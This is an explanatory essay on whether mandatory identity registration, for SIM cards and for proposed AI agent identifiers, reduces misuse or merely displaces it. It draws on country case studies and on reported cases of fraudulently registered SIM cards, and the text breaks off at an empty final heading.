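# Would mandatory identity registration for AI agents reduce misuse or displace it?

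## What do SIM and AI agent registration require?

SIM registration laws require people to prove their identity to activate a mobile phone's SIM card or keep it active. The SIM card is the chip that connects the phone to a network under a particular number. Most countries now have these laws, usually in the name of fighting crime or terrorism. AI agents, programs that can browse, buy and send messages on someone's behalf, have prompted a similar proposal that agents acting online carry a code traceable to a person or company. Both ideas rest on the expectation that people misbehave less when somebody can find out who they are. Governments have been testing that expectation on phones for about two decades and have barely begun to test it on agents, so SIM registration is the closest existing test of how agent registration might work.

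### Prepaid cards and what a registration rule adds

Customers on monthly phone contracts use the service before paying for it, so the operator runs a credit check and keeps personal details for billing, according to *SIM Card Registration* by the campaign group Privacy International. Prepaid customers pay in advance, which gives the operator no such reason to keep their details, and anonymity was a by-product. The Council of the EU (2025) described prepaid cards as among the cheapest ways to use a phone, sold in supermarkets and petrol stations without a subscription or contract. In countries without a registration rule, buyers can activate the card just by purchasing credit, according to *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs*, a policy page from the mobile operators' trade association, GSMA.

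*Access to Mobile Services and Proof of Identity 2021*, a GSMA study (Yongo, 2021), put prepaid connections at 72 percent of the world's mobile subscriptions in 2020. The share was 94 percent in Africa, 77 percent in Asia and 47 percent in Europe. Privacy International put the North American share at only 21 percent. This difference may help explain why American arguments about anonymous prepaid phones tend to be about "burner" phones and drug dealers, while in Nigeria or Bangladesh they are about nearly everybody's phone.

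A registration rule puts an identity check in front of activation. The operator must record the customer's name, address and identity number, or verify them, and in some countries must also take fingerprints or a facial scan. The result is a register: a database that links an identifier, here a phone number, to a person or company. Who holds the register and who checks it varies a good deal. Yongo sorted the countries with a rule into three models:

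- Under "capture and store", which 80 percent of them used at the end of 2020, the operator copies the customer's document, keeps the copy, and hands over the record when the government requests it, usually with a warrant.
- Under "capture and share" (7 percent) the operator must pass customer profiles to the government without waiting for a request.
- Under "capture and validate" (13 percent) the operator queries a government database or a smartcard and gets back a yes or a no, typically without seeing anything else the state holds on the customer.

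These differences affect how far the register can be trusted. An operator that only stores a photocopy of an identity card can't compare it with a government record, so it can accept a forged or borrowed card as genuine. Yongo expected more countries to move to validation as their digital identity systems matured, and several have since tightened their checks. A 2026 Indonesian regulation requires citizens to supply biometric data along with their national identity number (Biometric Update, *Indonesia mandates biometric SIM registration*). Japan will require operators to read the chip in a customer's identity document for most face-to-face checks from April 2027 (Telecompaper, *Operators flag implementation challenges to Japan's new SIM verification rules*). Papua New Guinea is tying SIM cards to its national digital identity, with a 12-month transition (Macdonald, 2026, *PNG finalizes rules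 linking SIM cards to SevisPass digital ID*).

Registering new customers is easier than dealing with the anonymous SIM cards already in use. Governments usually set a deadline for registering those cards and disconnect any that miss it. Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* lists many examples. Belgium gave existing users six months, until June 7, 2017. By then roughly 85 percent of subscribers had registered, and the rest were due to lose their service at midnight. Austria began registering new prepaid cards in January 2019 and gave holders of old ones until September. Moldova's cabinet has chosen a more lenient approach. Its draft law would require an identity card for every new purchase, according to Moldpres' *New rules for selling mobile phone SIM cards*, but people who already have an active prepaid card would not need to register it, according to Logos Press'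 *Moldova ends mobile SIM anonymity with mandatory ID verification*. This exemption saves existing users the trouble of registering, but it also leaves anonymous numbers in circulation for as long as their owners keep them active or can sell them.

Some governments also cap the number of SIM cards each person can have. Comparitech's survey, *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens*, reports that Tanzania allows one per network and Singapore allows three in total. Some governments also impose criminal penalties. In Tanzania, an unregistered card can bring a fine of more than $1,860, a year in prison, or both.

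### How far SIM registration has spread

Yongo's count for the GSMA found 157 countries with mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards in February 2021, two more than a year before, and estimated that these countries had 93 percent of the world's prepaid SIMs. The newest count, by the consumer technology site Comparitech, found over 160 in 2024/25. Comparitech's list is less well documented than the GSMA's, but the two are broadly consistent. Biometric requirements have spread faster, from 8 percent of the countries with mandatory registration in Yongo's count, or about a dozen, to just over 35 countries in Comparitech's.

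Nearly all African countries require SIM registration. Cullen International's *SIM card registration in sub Saharan Africa* (2023), a survey by a regulatory research firm, found it mandatory in all 17 jurisdictions covered. Europe is more divided because the EU has no common rule. Cullen International's *19 EU countries mandate the registration of prepaid customers* (2025) found that 19 of the 28 European countries studied require registration, with proposals pending in Latvia and Malta.

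All these totals are slightly uncertain. Privacy International's lists for 2021 put the Bahamas and Samoa among both the countries with a law and those without one. They also count Malta as having a rule that Cullen International found still pending there four years later. Partial rules make the totals less certain still. Japan, for example, requires registration for SIM cards that carry voice calls but not for data-only cards. Some countries have also moved away from registration. Romania's Constitutional Court struck down a registration ordinance in 2020, the second time it had ruled against such a measure, and Mauritius dropped its requirement at the end of 2024.

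The United States is the largest country without a SIM registration rule. Comparitech lists the United Kingdom, Canada, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania and the Czech Republic as also having none. According to the GSMA, the British, American and Czech governments considered registration and rejected it after concluding that loopholes and practical difficulties outweighed its merits. The GSMA has an interest in citing these decisions because it opposes mandatory registration, and its members would have to run and largely pay for the checks.

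The American position may change. On April 30, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, released a proposal for public comment titled *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026). The agency asks whether phone companies should have to obtain a name, a physical address, a government-issued identity number and an alternative phone number from every new or renewing customer before providing service. High-volume customers would also have to state how they intend to use the service and give the internet address from which they will place their calls. An FCC fact sheet for an earlier draft mentions copies of identity documents, and records that companies would keep for at least four years after a customer leaves. The proposal is modeled on banking, where "know your customer" rules have long required banks to identify whoever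 opens an account. American phone companies already have a general duty to know their customers, but the FCC has never specified how to meet it, and it thinks some companies do too little.

This is still a proposal. Gioino (2026), in *A new FCC proposal could spell the end of the burner phone*, reports that banking groups support it, while two civil liberties organisations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, oppose it.

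### AI agents and the people behind them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself, such as browsing, buying, writing code or sending messages. Unlike a phone line, which has one subscriber, an agent usually has several parties behind it, so any rule about its identity has to specify which of them to identify.

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book her a flight to Lisbon for under $400. The lab that trained the underlying model is the developer. The travel company that runs the agent and offers it to customers is the deployer. The traveller, on whose behalf the agent acts, is the principal. The airline whose website takes the booking is the counterparty, a term that covers any website, service, person or other agent that an agent deals with. One person can fill more than one of these roles. Someone who runs an agent on his own computer with an open-weight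 model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) to buy himself concert tickets is both deployer and principal, and the developer may never know he is using the model.

Authentication means checking that someone or something is who or what it claims to be. When an agent books a flight, the airline checks that it is the travel company's agent and not a program posing as it. Authorisation means checking that the agent has permission for the particular action, in this case that the traveller agreed to this flight, at this price, on this card. Traceability is the ability to follow an action back to the person or company responsible for it. If the agent reserves forty seats and abandons them, the airline wants to reach the travel company, and perhaps the traveller, afterwards.

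People often treat authentication, authorisation and traceability as one thing called "identity", but an agent can pass one check and fail another. A fully authenticated agent can buy a $900 ticket that the traveller never approved. An agent acting for a thief with somebody else's card can pass both authentication and authorisation, and then only traceability helps the victim.

SIM registration provides little beyond traceability, and even that is incomplete. It lets the state identify the owner of a card and, in Privacy International's words, "infer who is most likely making a call", but the owner may have lent, lost or sold the phone. With agents, the inference takes more steps. An agent identifier is a code or cryptographic credential that marks an action as coming from a particular agent, and a register would link that identifier to a person or company. If the register lists the travel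 company, an investigator still has to get the traveller's name from the company's records. If it lists the traveller, it has to cover every private person who ever uses an agent.

SIM registration also relies on mobile operators to turn away unregistered customers. A SIM card does not work until a licensed operator connects it, and a country has only a handful of operators, so the government has few companies to regulate and fine. An agent running on its owner's computer needs no such connection, so the developer, the company that hosts the agent, or the websites it visits would have to do the refusing. Current bills and technical standards differ more on who should refuse unregistered agents than on almost any other point.

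### Three ways to less misuse

Registration could reduce misuse by deterring people, making investigations easier, and letting someone revoke an offender's access. The FCC expects its proposal to have the first two effects, keeping some scammers off the network and helping enforcers identify those who get on. Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. promised the same two effects when he signed his country's SIM registration law in 2022, saying it would give police the tools to solve crimes committed with SIM cards and provide "a strong deterrence".

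Registration deters someone planning to defraud pensioners by phone only if he believes the number will lead to him, and he won't believe that if he can cheaply get a number that leads to someone else. Straw registration means registering an identity in one person's name for another person's use, with or without the first person's knowledge. The GSMA warns that a registration rule may itself create an underground market in fraudulently registered or stolen SIM cards, because people who want anonymity would then have a reason to pay for it. The rule then mostly deters people who can't afford such a card or don't know where to buy one, and professional criminals are unlikely to be among them.

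After harm has occurred, police can use the register to match a phone number to a name. How useful the name is depends on whether it is the right one and whether police can reach that person. If someone registered the SIM card for another person, their name can still help if they are willing to say who asked them to do it. But a wrong name can also lead police to someone whose missing identity card was used to register the SIM.

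An operator can disconnect an anonymous SIM card without a register, but the customer can buy another the same afternoon. Registration gives operators a chance to recognise him when he does, provided he uses the same name and they tell one another whom they have barred. The caps in Tanzania and Singapore also rely on linking numbers to names. They do little to stop someone who needs one phone, but a fraud that uses hundreds of numbers a week needs hundreds of names. For agents, revocation would mean withdrawing an identifier so that counterparties stop dealing with whoever holds it. One withdrawal might stop thousands of actions an hour, but only where counterparties check identifiers and turn away agents that have none.

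### Displacement and the net reduction

Displacement is the movement of misuse to another channel, method, place or target after a rule closes the first one. ERR News' *Nothing to be gained from pre-paid SIM card ban* reported that a technology trade association objected to the Estonian interior ministry's plan to end anonymous prepaid cards because roaming, social apps and encrypted messaging offered easy alternatives. The association was lobbying for firms that sell the cards, and the report included no measurements to support its prediction. Still, the objection is relevant, because a government can learn very little from a fall in crimes committed with prepaid phones until somebody has looked at what happened on the apps.

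Three quantities are enough to put the objection into numbers. Let r be the share of misuse that leaves the regulated channel because of the rule. Let s be the share of that departing misuse which reappears elsewhere, and let h be the average harm of a displaced offence relative to the original, so that h = 1 means equally bad. Start with total harm of 1. After the rule, 1 − r remains on the channel, and r × s × h has turned up somewhere else. Subtract both from 1 and what is left is

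net reduction = r × (1 − s × h)

In an invented example, a rule drives out 40 percent of misuse, 70 percent of that moves elsewhere, and each displaced offence does 10 percent more harm than before. Then s × h is 0.7 × 1.1, or 0.77, and the net reduction is 0.4 × 0.23, or about 9 percent. An official who looked only at the regulated channel would report a fall of 40 percent. If only 30 percent moves and does the same harm as before, the net reduction is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 percent. The table adds two less favourable cases, also invented.

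| r | s | h | s × h | Net reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.1 | 0.77 | about 9% |
| 40% | 30% | 1.0 | 0.30 | 28% |
| 40% | 90% | 1.3 | 1.17 | about −7% (harm rises) |
| 80% | 90% | 1.3 | 1.17 | about −14% (harm rises) |

Total harm rises whenever s × h exceeds 1. Since s cannot be more than 1, this happens only if displaced offences are more harmful than the originals, and they must be considerably more harmful if many offenders give up. If s is 70 percent, for example, h must exceed about 1.43. The last two rows differ only in r. Once s × h is above 1, stricter enforcement increases total harm because it pushes more people towards the more harmful alternative.

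A fraudster who buys a SIM card in a stranger's name, a practice called straw registration, has changed his method, so his crime has been displaced in the ordinary sense. But r does not count him, because he is still on the phone network. Easy straw registration therefore shows up as a low r, which a government can mistake for weak enforcement when the problem is that the registered names are wrong.

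None of the three quantities is easy to measure. To estimate r, one would first want to know how much misuse passes through the channel, and the FCC has to ask the public in its proposal to what extent bad actors use prepaid service for illegal calls. The civil liberties groups' filing, as Gioino reported it, cites another federal agency's finding that most illegal robocalls originate overseas, where an American identity check may not reach. The share also depends on which total is used. The FCC cites an estimate of $850 million a year lost to calling scams, while the banking groups that support its proposal cite nearly $200 billion in fraud and scam losses in 2024. The two figures surely rest on different methods, but if both are roughly right, a rule that ended every calling scam in the country would remove less than half a percent of the larger sum. The difficulty with s is that displaced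 offences appear in another company's complaints or another country's statistics, where people may not connect them with a rule about SIM cards.

Solving more cases is a benefit the formula doesn't count. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 frauds a year both before and after a registration rule, but the police trace 50 offenders before it and 150 after. The net reduction is zero, but 100 more offenders face a court, and some of their victims may get their money back. If those convictions later deter other people or keep repeat offenders in prison, the effect will show up in r. Until then, the extra cases need to be counted separately.

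## Did compulsory SIM registration reduce crime?

Nobody has shown that compulsory SIM registration reduced crime. More than 150 countries have adopted it, but few governments seem to have planned how to measure its effect. The available figures are mostly year-to-year comparisons by police forces and business groups, and they are too weak to rule out a modest benefit. Judging by what happened in Mexico, a large benefit looks unlikely, at least where shops can't check a customer's documents.

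### What the GSMA reviews examined

Critics of SIM registration often rely on a GSMA finding. *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013) reported that there was no empirical evidence that registering prepaid users reduces crime. The GSMA also knew of no evidence that countries without a registration rule run a greater risk of crime or terrorism. *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) repeated the point about crime, and the GSMA still holds that position.

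The GSMA's 2013 paper drew on case studies and press reports from countries that had introduced the rule. It also cited an earlier paper on African countries from the German research institute DIW and a 2006 survey of policies in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 2016 paper is largely advice on how to run a registration scheme, and neither review was a statistical study.

The GSMA's members bear most of the cost of registration, so it is worth looking for evidence that the GSMA may have missed. A government with convincing figures could easily refute its claim, and governments have had a chance to do so. In 2012 the European Commission invited all EU member states to send evidence that SIM registration had helped or could help. After the Commission examined the replies, Cecilia Malmström, the commissioner for home affairs, said there was no evidence "of any need for a common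 EU approach". The GSMA quotes her in support of its claim, but this slightly overstates what she said. She was considering whether the EU needed a common rule, and a national rule might be useful in one country without being worth imposing on the rest. Still, if a member state had sent proof of a large fall in crime, she would probably have mentioned it.

Several other organisations have taken the same view, but it isn't clear that many did their own research. ENACT (2020), a research programme on organised crime in Africa, saw no evidence that registration reduces crime or helps law enforcement. *Crime: Has simcard registration achieved objective?*, in the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen, referred to "various studies" with the same result. In 2020 the British police inspectorate suggested a review of SIM registration, and the civil liberties group Statewatch quoted the GSMA's account of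 Mexico in arguing against the review. Treating these as separate findings risks counting the GSMA's several times.

Krishnakumar came to a similar conclusion in *Missed Connections*, a law journal article on the spread of these rules. He described the evidence offered for them as largely anecdotal and pointed out that the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, all frequent targets of terrorist plots with sophisticated security services, had not adopted such rules. Statewatch went further, claiming that the evidence clearly shows registration has no direct effect on crime, but there are too few studies to support that claim.

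### Mexico's three registers

Mexico has legislated for a register of mobile phone users three times. The 2009 register lasted about three years. According to the GSMA's summary, the Senate justified the repeal partly with statistics showing that recorded daily extortion calls rose by 40 percent and kidnappings by 8 percent between 2009 and 2010. A policy assessment also concluded that the register had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute those crimes.

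These figures make it hard to argue that the register sharply reduced extortion, but they don't show that it made extortion worse. The register began during 2009, so that year is a poor baseline. Mexico's drug war was also escalating, and homicides rose by roughly 30 percent between 2009 and 2010. Without a register, extortion calls might have risen by 35 percent or 45 percent, and the Senate's figures don't show which.

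The Senate's other reasons suggest how the register failed. It thought the law wrongly assumed that criminals would use SIM cards registered to themselves or their accomplices. Operators sold cards through thousands of distributors, who could not always verify what customers told them. Customers who moved house had no incentive to update their details. The Senate thought the rule had probably encouraged phone theft, false registration and the use of unregistered cards from abroad. If so, extortionists mostly stayed on the phone network under other people's names, and very little misuse moved off it. The Senate also worried that police might accuse an innocent person whose identity a criminal had stolen.

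Mexico tried again in 2021 with rules that would link SIM registration to biometric data, Coda Story reported. The Supreme Court annulled this second register, PANAUT, before it came into operation, so there are no crime figures to judge it by. President Claudia Sheinbaum later proposed a new register that would require operators to disable lines not linked to a person, according to Reforma. *La ampliación de la vigilancia estatal*, a statement by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on human rights in technology, likened the new register to PANAUT.

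Mexico's current scheme began on January 9, 2026. Every active line must be linked to its holder's official details and CURP, the national population code, El Cronista reported at the start. The telecommunications regulator hopes this will reduce the anonymity behind fraud and extortion. The original plan was to block unlinked lines in May. In June the regulator extended the deadline and staggered it for prepaid customers, according to El Financiero's *Registro de líneas móviles en México* (2026). Suspensions were then due to begin on August 15 with unlinked lines whose numbers end in zero, according to Tribuna's *Registro de líneas telefónicas es clave para combatir el fraude* (2026).

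Registration itself has gone fairly well. In November the total passed 100 million lines, 83.5 percent of the target, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Registro de líneas celulares supera los 100 millones en México* (2026). By December 5 it had reached 107.8 million, according to Periódico Correo's *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares* (2026). That is about 90 percent of the target implied by the November figures. It exceeds Mexico's 103.2 million mobile phone users because some people have several lines.

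The trend in extortion is much less clear. A survey cited by Coparmex, a Mexican employers' confederation, found that two in three extortions took place by telephone, according to Mexico Daily Post's *Extortion skyrockets in 2025* (2026). News reports based on official data for 2026 describe both a stable level of extortion and a steep rise. Vanguardia's *Persiste extorsión en México* (2026) reported 32 victims a day from January to July, against 33 a day in 2025 and 30 in 2024. Vanguardia's *El delito de extorsión no se ha logrado disminuir* (2026) reported an average of 950 victims a month for the first nine months, with no fall despite a national anti-extortion strategy. However, La Capital's *La extorsión crece en 18 entidades* (2026) reported that Coparmex announced in December a rise of 15.7 percent for January to October.

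Most of the disagreement comes from how Coparmex counted attempts.

| Period in 2026 | Crimes counted | Victims | Victims per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July (Vanguardia) | Appears to be completed extortions only | 6,702 | 32 |
| January–October (La Capital) | Completed extortions | 9,591 | 32 |
| January–October (La Capital) | Completed and attempted extortions | 11,058 | 36 |

The national security secretariat began separating attempted from completed extortions in 2026, and Coparmex added the two together. The 15.7 percent increase it reported implies about 9,560 victims in the same months of 2025. If that 2025 total included attempts, extortion did rise by 15.7 percent. If it covered only completed extortions, it should be compared with the 9,591 victims of completed extortion in 2026, and the number of victims hardly changed.

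Neither reading shows a fall, but it is too early to judge the register. The figures for January to July predate the first suspensions that were due, and the deadlines for the remaining lines run to around the end of the year. An extortionist with an unlinked phone could therefore have kept using it for most of the period these statistics cover.

### The Philippines, Nigeria and Pakistan

The most favourable official figure comes from the Philippines, where the national police recorded a 42.9 percent reduction in cybercrime after the 2022 registration act was fully implemented, the Manila Bulletin reported in January 2024. The police had supported the law from the start. Their chief at the time, Rodolfo Azurin, was confident that its benefits outweighed privacy and other concerns, according to the Inquirer's *PNP: 'More teeth' vs online crimes with SIM card law*. Agham, a group of scientists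 and technologists, objected that the law would punish ordinary people who failed to register while missing the criminal groups it was aimed at.

The 42.9 percent fall is weak evidence that registration reduced scam texts. The police had only about six months of results after the final registration deadline in July 2023, and they were assessing a policy they had campaigned for. The figure also covers cybercrime in general, which under Philippine law includes online libel committed through social media accounts. If libel cases fell as much as text scams did, something other than SIM registration was probably responsible, such as a change in how the police recorded complaints. If only scams that depend on phone numbers fell, the police would have a much better argument, but someone would still need to check whether the scammers had moved to messaging apps.

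The effect in Nigeria is harder to assess. In December 2020 the government ordered operators to link SIM cards to national identity numbers, which officials hoped would help them trace kidnappers. The link addressed a real weakness, since the GSMA had described Nigeria's system in 2016 as collecting biometric data without validating it against a national identity database. But nobody seems to have published a count of ransom calls before and after the change, or of how many calls the police traced to the right person. Total kidnappings wouldn't be a good substitute. Kidnappers also usually have their victim's phone, so a ransom call can come from a correctly registered SIM card that identifies only the victim.

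Pakistan introduced its strictest checks after the Taliban attack on an army-run school in Peshawar in December 2014, which killed more than 130 students. One measure in the government's 20-point plan against terrorism required over 100 million people to verify their SIM cards with fingerprints or lose phone service, according to The Express Tribune's *SIM verification policy will do little to curb terrorism* (2015). Operators checked the prints against the national identity database, which addressed the problem that Mexico's distributors had faced in 2009.

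Militant violence in Pakistan fell considerably over the next few years. But the army had launched a major offensive in North Waziristan, the militants' main stronghold, six months before the school attack, and the same 20-point plan brought in military courts and resumed executions. Registering SIM cards by fingerprint may have contributed to the fall, but it would be very hard to separate its effect from that of the offensive.

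### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Governments tend to pass registration laws when crime is unusually bad or just after an attack. Crime often falls from a peak by itself, so the law will seem to have worked even if it did nothing. If a government passes the law during a long rise in crime, as Mexico did in 2009, it will look useless or harmful even if it slowed the rise.

Changes in reporting can be just as misleading. Mexico's statistics institute estimates that 97.5 percent of extortion cases never reach the official figures, because victims don't report them or the authorities don't open an investigation. Suppose there are 100,000 extortions a year, two thirds of them by phone, and 2,500 enter the records. If a register prevents one in ten of the phone extortions and displaces none, the true total falls by about 7 percent, to 93,300. But if the share entering the records also rises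 from 2.5 to 2.7 percent, the official count rises from 2,500 to about 2,520.

In late 2025, Mexico's Congress approved a law with sentences of up to 42 years for extortion, under which the authorities are supposed to investigate without waiting for a victim's complaint (El País, 2025). The longer sentences might deter extortion, while the new duty to investigate might increase the number of recorded cases. Both changes came shortly before the phone register, so a simple comparison of 2025 with 2026 can't separate the register's effect from theirs.

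Differences between Mexican states show how much these other influences can matter. The research group México Evalúa found that the number of extortion victims fell by 13 percent between 2025 and 2026 in the eight states that the federal strategy treats as priorities, and rose by 30 percent in the rest of the country (Cuarto Poder's *Extorsión se dispara 65 %, advierte ONG* (2026)). The phone register applies in every state, so it can't easily explain the gap. Extra policing might explain it, or gangs might have moved to states with less policing. Some of the change may come from poor records. In Coparmex's figures, the count in Zacatecas rose from 56 victims to 375, about a fifth of the national increase, but México Evalúa warned of inconsistencies in that state's data. With changes this large, a 5 or 10 percent effect from SIM registration could easily go undetected.

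For the same reason, the GSMA's finding is not evidence that registration has no effect. Several large, careful studies that found no effect would suggest that it was small or zero. But no published study seems to have compared crime across countries or dates in a way that isolates SIM registration, so there is no effect size to report.

Such a study is feasible. Countries adopted the rule at different times, so researchers could compare the change in crime in countries that had just adopted it with the change over the same years in similar countries that hadn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes influences that affected both groups, such as the worldwide spread of smartphones, but not a police campaign that began in one country along with its register. Countries also define and record extortion and fraud very differently, so it might work better to compare regions of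 one country that enforced the rule at different times.

A study published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, took a similar approach to a related question, using six years of data from Pakistani districts to examine how mobile phone shutdowns affect violence. Earlier studies often examined places where phone coverage was expanding, but poverty can affect both where companies build networks and where violence occurs. Following the same districts over time helps with that problem. However, a shutdown cuts off everyone's phone, so the study can't show what happens when people keep their phones but lose their anonymity.

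Mexico may have accidentally created a better test. The last digit of a phone number should be unrelated to whether its owner is an extortionist. If the regulator suspends unlinked lines one digit at a time, researchers could compare the change in complaints about calls from numbers ending in zero before and after August 15 with the change for numbers not yet due for suspension. A drop in complaints about zeros alone would be good evidence that enforcement stopped some of those phones from being used for extortion. It wouldn't prove that total extortion fell, because an extortionist who lost a number ending in zero could switch to one ending in seven. Researchers would therefore also need to look at the other digits, foreign numbers and messaging apps, and allow for callers who display a false number.

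### What a subscriber's name is worth to investigators

Governments justify compulsory SIM registration mainly as a way to help police catch criminals, according to the GSMA's *Mandatory 'real name' registration by prepaid SIM card users*. Mexican officials make the same argument for the current register, which they say will help when a phone number is connected with fraud, harassment or extortion.

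Harassment may be the best of these examples. A man who sends threats to a former partner may simply use his own prepaid phone, and then a register can give the police his name in minutes. Someone planning to extort businesses has good reason to get a SIM card in another person's name. Registration probably helps most with careless offenders, and a solved harassment case won't show up in statistics on kidnapping or organised extortion.

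In interviews for *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (2023), a study in Kenya and Tanzania, participants overwhelmingly supported registration. They thought it made fraudsters easier to track down and made people more careful about how they used their phones. One participant, describing SIM swapping, in which a thief takes over somebody's number, said that with registration "you can know the name of the person who has stolen from you". The participants' support deserves some weight because they have direct experience of the rule. But the interviews only show what they believe registration does, and the name on the register may not be the thief's.

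According to the GSMA, when the Swiss parliament debated registration in 2003, the politician Doris Leuthard said that 60 to 70 percent of intercept operations involved prepaid phones, rising to between 90 and 100 percent in organised crime cases. Serious criminals seem to have valued the anonymity of these phones, but police could still find and intercept many of them before Switzerland had a register. A registered name might have saved police time, but they didn't always need one.

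A phone's serial numbers, sales records and list of calls can all lead police to a suspect without a subscriber's name. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, police found a mobile phone in a bomb that had failed to explode. Spain did not yet require registration of prepaid cards, but investigators traced the SIM card through its distributors to a shop in the city and made their first arrests two days after the attack. To show that they solved a case because of a register, police would have to explain what they learned from it that they couldn't have learned in time from these other records.

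After the London bombings of July 2005, a group of experts from the police, intelligence agencies and phone companies examined compulsory SIM registration. Their confidential report concluded that it "would not deliver any significant new benefits to the investigatory process", and they thought it would weaken existing voluntary registration schemes. The quoted passage gives no reason, but a plausible one is that compulsion would add false names from people who would not have registered by choice. The phone companies had a financial interest in this conclusion. The police and intelligence agencies did not, and one would expect them to want more information about suspects, so their agreement is some of the best testimony against compulsory registration. A serious drawback is that outsiders can't check the report's reasoning. It is also about 20 years old, and phone fraud was a much smaller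 problem then.

The quality of the register matters a great deal. The GSMA reported in 2016 that Australian law enforcement agencies had found identity checks fairly easy to get around because shop staff had trouble validating documents. It considered live checks against a national identity database the most effective approach and the least vulnerable to identity fraud, and gave Pakistan as an example. So SIM registration is most likely to reduce crime in a country with a complete identity database, fingerprint checks at every point of sale, and police who follow up the names they get. Mexico's 2009 register met few of these conditions, so its failure is weak evidence about how a system that meets them all would perform.

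Even accurate records go out of date. According to ENACT, Tanzania's law did not provide for removing subscribers from the register as soon as the state issued their death certificates, so criminals could keep using dead people's details. Krishnakumar worked through several hypothetical investigations, including a lost phone, a bomb plot and a lone attacker, to see which assumptions must hold for subscriber data to be useful. His cases help explain when registration could matter, but they are not evidence of how often police meet such cases in practice.

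Police forces could answer much of this question from their own files by taking a random sample of requests for subscriber details. For each request, they would record whether the named person was the offender, whether that person led them to the offender, and whether they already had the name from another source. If 30 requests in 100 led to an offender police would not otherwise have found, registration would be a valuable investigative tool even if it had no effect on the crime rate. The case for registering an entire population would be much weaker if only one in 100 did.

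## How do criminals get phone numbers registered to other people?

Criminals mostly buy them. Some sellers are ordinary people who register SIM cards in their own names and hand them over. Others are shop staff who register extra cards in a customer's name without their knowledge, or companies that rent out numbers by the thousand. How much a registration rule deters criminals therefore depends a good deal on the price of using a number registered to someone else, which is often low. A SIM card cost about $6 in one Delhi case, and using a British number once to open an online account cost about ten cents.

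### Where the numbers come from

The simplest method is straw registration, in which someone agrees to register a SIM card in their own name for another person to use. In August 2026 Singapore's police arrested 20 people, the youngest aged 16, and were investigating another 42, according to AsiaOne's *20 people arrested, 42 under probe for fraudulently registering SIM cards* (2026). Syndicates allegedly paid recruits S$10 to S$20 (roughly US$8 to US$16) for each card. Each recruit bought cards from several retailers and gave a courier 10 to 33 of them. The identity check worked as designed, since the buyers registered under their real names, but a check at the time of purchase can't establish who will use the card later.

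The register probably helped police find these recruits. In five operations between January and August, police arrested or investigated about 270 people. But a recruit may know nobody in the syndicate except the courier, so finding the recruit may not lead police to the person who made the scam calls.

Dishonest sellers are a bigger problem for the register because the person who is supposed to check the customer's identity falsifies it. In September 2026 India's Central Bureau of Investigation arrested an area distributor for the operator Airtel, according to Free Press Journal's *CBI Arrests Airtel Distributor Over Illegal SIM Sales Linked To Cyber Frauds* (2026). Investigators recovered more than 1,300 SIM cards, over 700 of which had allegedly been issued by misusing the credentials of sales outlets. They linked the operation to at least 73 cybercrime cases. The operator's control over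 its own sales network had failed. In an older and far larger case, a Singapore man who had supplied phone shops with over 66,000 illegal cards received a four-year prison sentence in 2016, according to TeleGeography's *Liberty vs Security*.

Biometric checks make it harder to register a SIM card with a forged or borrowed document, but a seller can misuse a real customer's biometrics. Delhi police arrested a licensed agent in July 2026. They say he admitted using customers' identity documents and biometric credentials to activate additional cards, which he sold for 500 to 600 rupees each (IANS, *Delhi telecom agent arrested for illegally activating SIM cards for cyber fraudsters*, 2026). Checking the credentials against the national database doesn't catch this, because they belong to a real person. Telling customers how many cards are registered in their names would help. Singapore introduced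 an online checker for this in February 2026, according to MDDI, its digital ministry.

Criminals can also bring in cards from abroad. Bhatkhande (2026) reports in *Pimpri-Chinchwad Police Bust Interstate SIM Card Racket Linked To Dubai Cyber Fraud* that police near Pune allege a group supplied 10,000 to 12,000 Indian SIM cards to a fraud network in Dubai. In Lithuania, suspects allegedly travelled around Europe buying cards in bulk from different operators, according to Vilnius police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network*. A national registration rule does little to stop this trade, because the country where the fraud happens doesn't control the identity check, and its police must ask another government for the registered name, if there is one.

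### Operation SIMCARTEL

A fraudster who only wants to open online accounts doesn't need a SIM card. Many websites text a code to each new user's phone number, and the user types it in to prove that the number works. Some companies keep thousands of SIM cards and sell the codes that arrive on them.

In October 2025, police shut down one of these businesses in Operation SIMCARTEL, with support from Europol, the EU's police agency. The service offered numbers from more than 80 countries, according to the State Police of Latvia. On October 10, officers seized 1,200 SIM boxes containing 40,000 SIM cards. A SIM box holds many cards and lets a computer operate them. Investigators also found hundreds of thousands of other cards, SecurityWeek reported. Police arrested seven people and took over five servers and two websites.

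The Latvian police estimate that customers used the service to create about 50 million accounts on more than 160 online services. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) lists the frauds that the network committed or enabled. Some fraudsters posed as police officers on the phone. Others pretended on WhatsApp to be a victim's son or daughter with a new number and an urgent bill, and others used the rented numbers as contact details for fake shops and banks.

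The figure of 50 million accounts is hard to reconcile with 40,000 cards, since each card would have had to verify 1,250. A vendor can generally use a card only once for each online service, according to Malaysians Must Know the Truth's *'Verifying' fake accounts via SMS cheaper than your coffee* (2025), a repost of a Malaysiakini article. With about 160 services, 50 million accounts would take at least 300,000 cards, even if customers used every number on every service. The hundreds of thousands of other cards explain some of the gap. The business had probably also thrown away many used cards, or else the estimate is too high.

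Many of these cards had gone through an identity check, because most countries require one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Criminal SIM Card Supply Network Busted by Europol* describes the numbers as registered to people from over 80 countries. Europol said the network obtained the cards through a global logistics operation, according to The Record's *SIM cards seized by Latvian state police*. If one country had tightened its rules, the service would have lost only that country's numbers. The websites' own check also failed, because it counted a working phone number as evidence of a separate person.

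### What a false account costs

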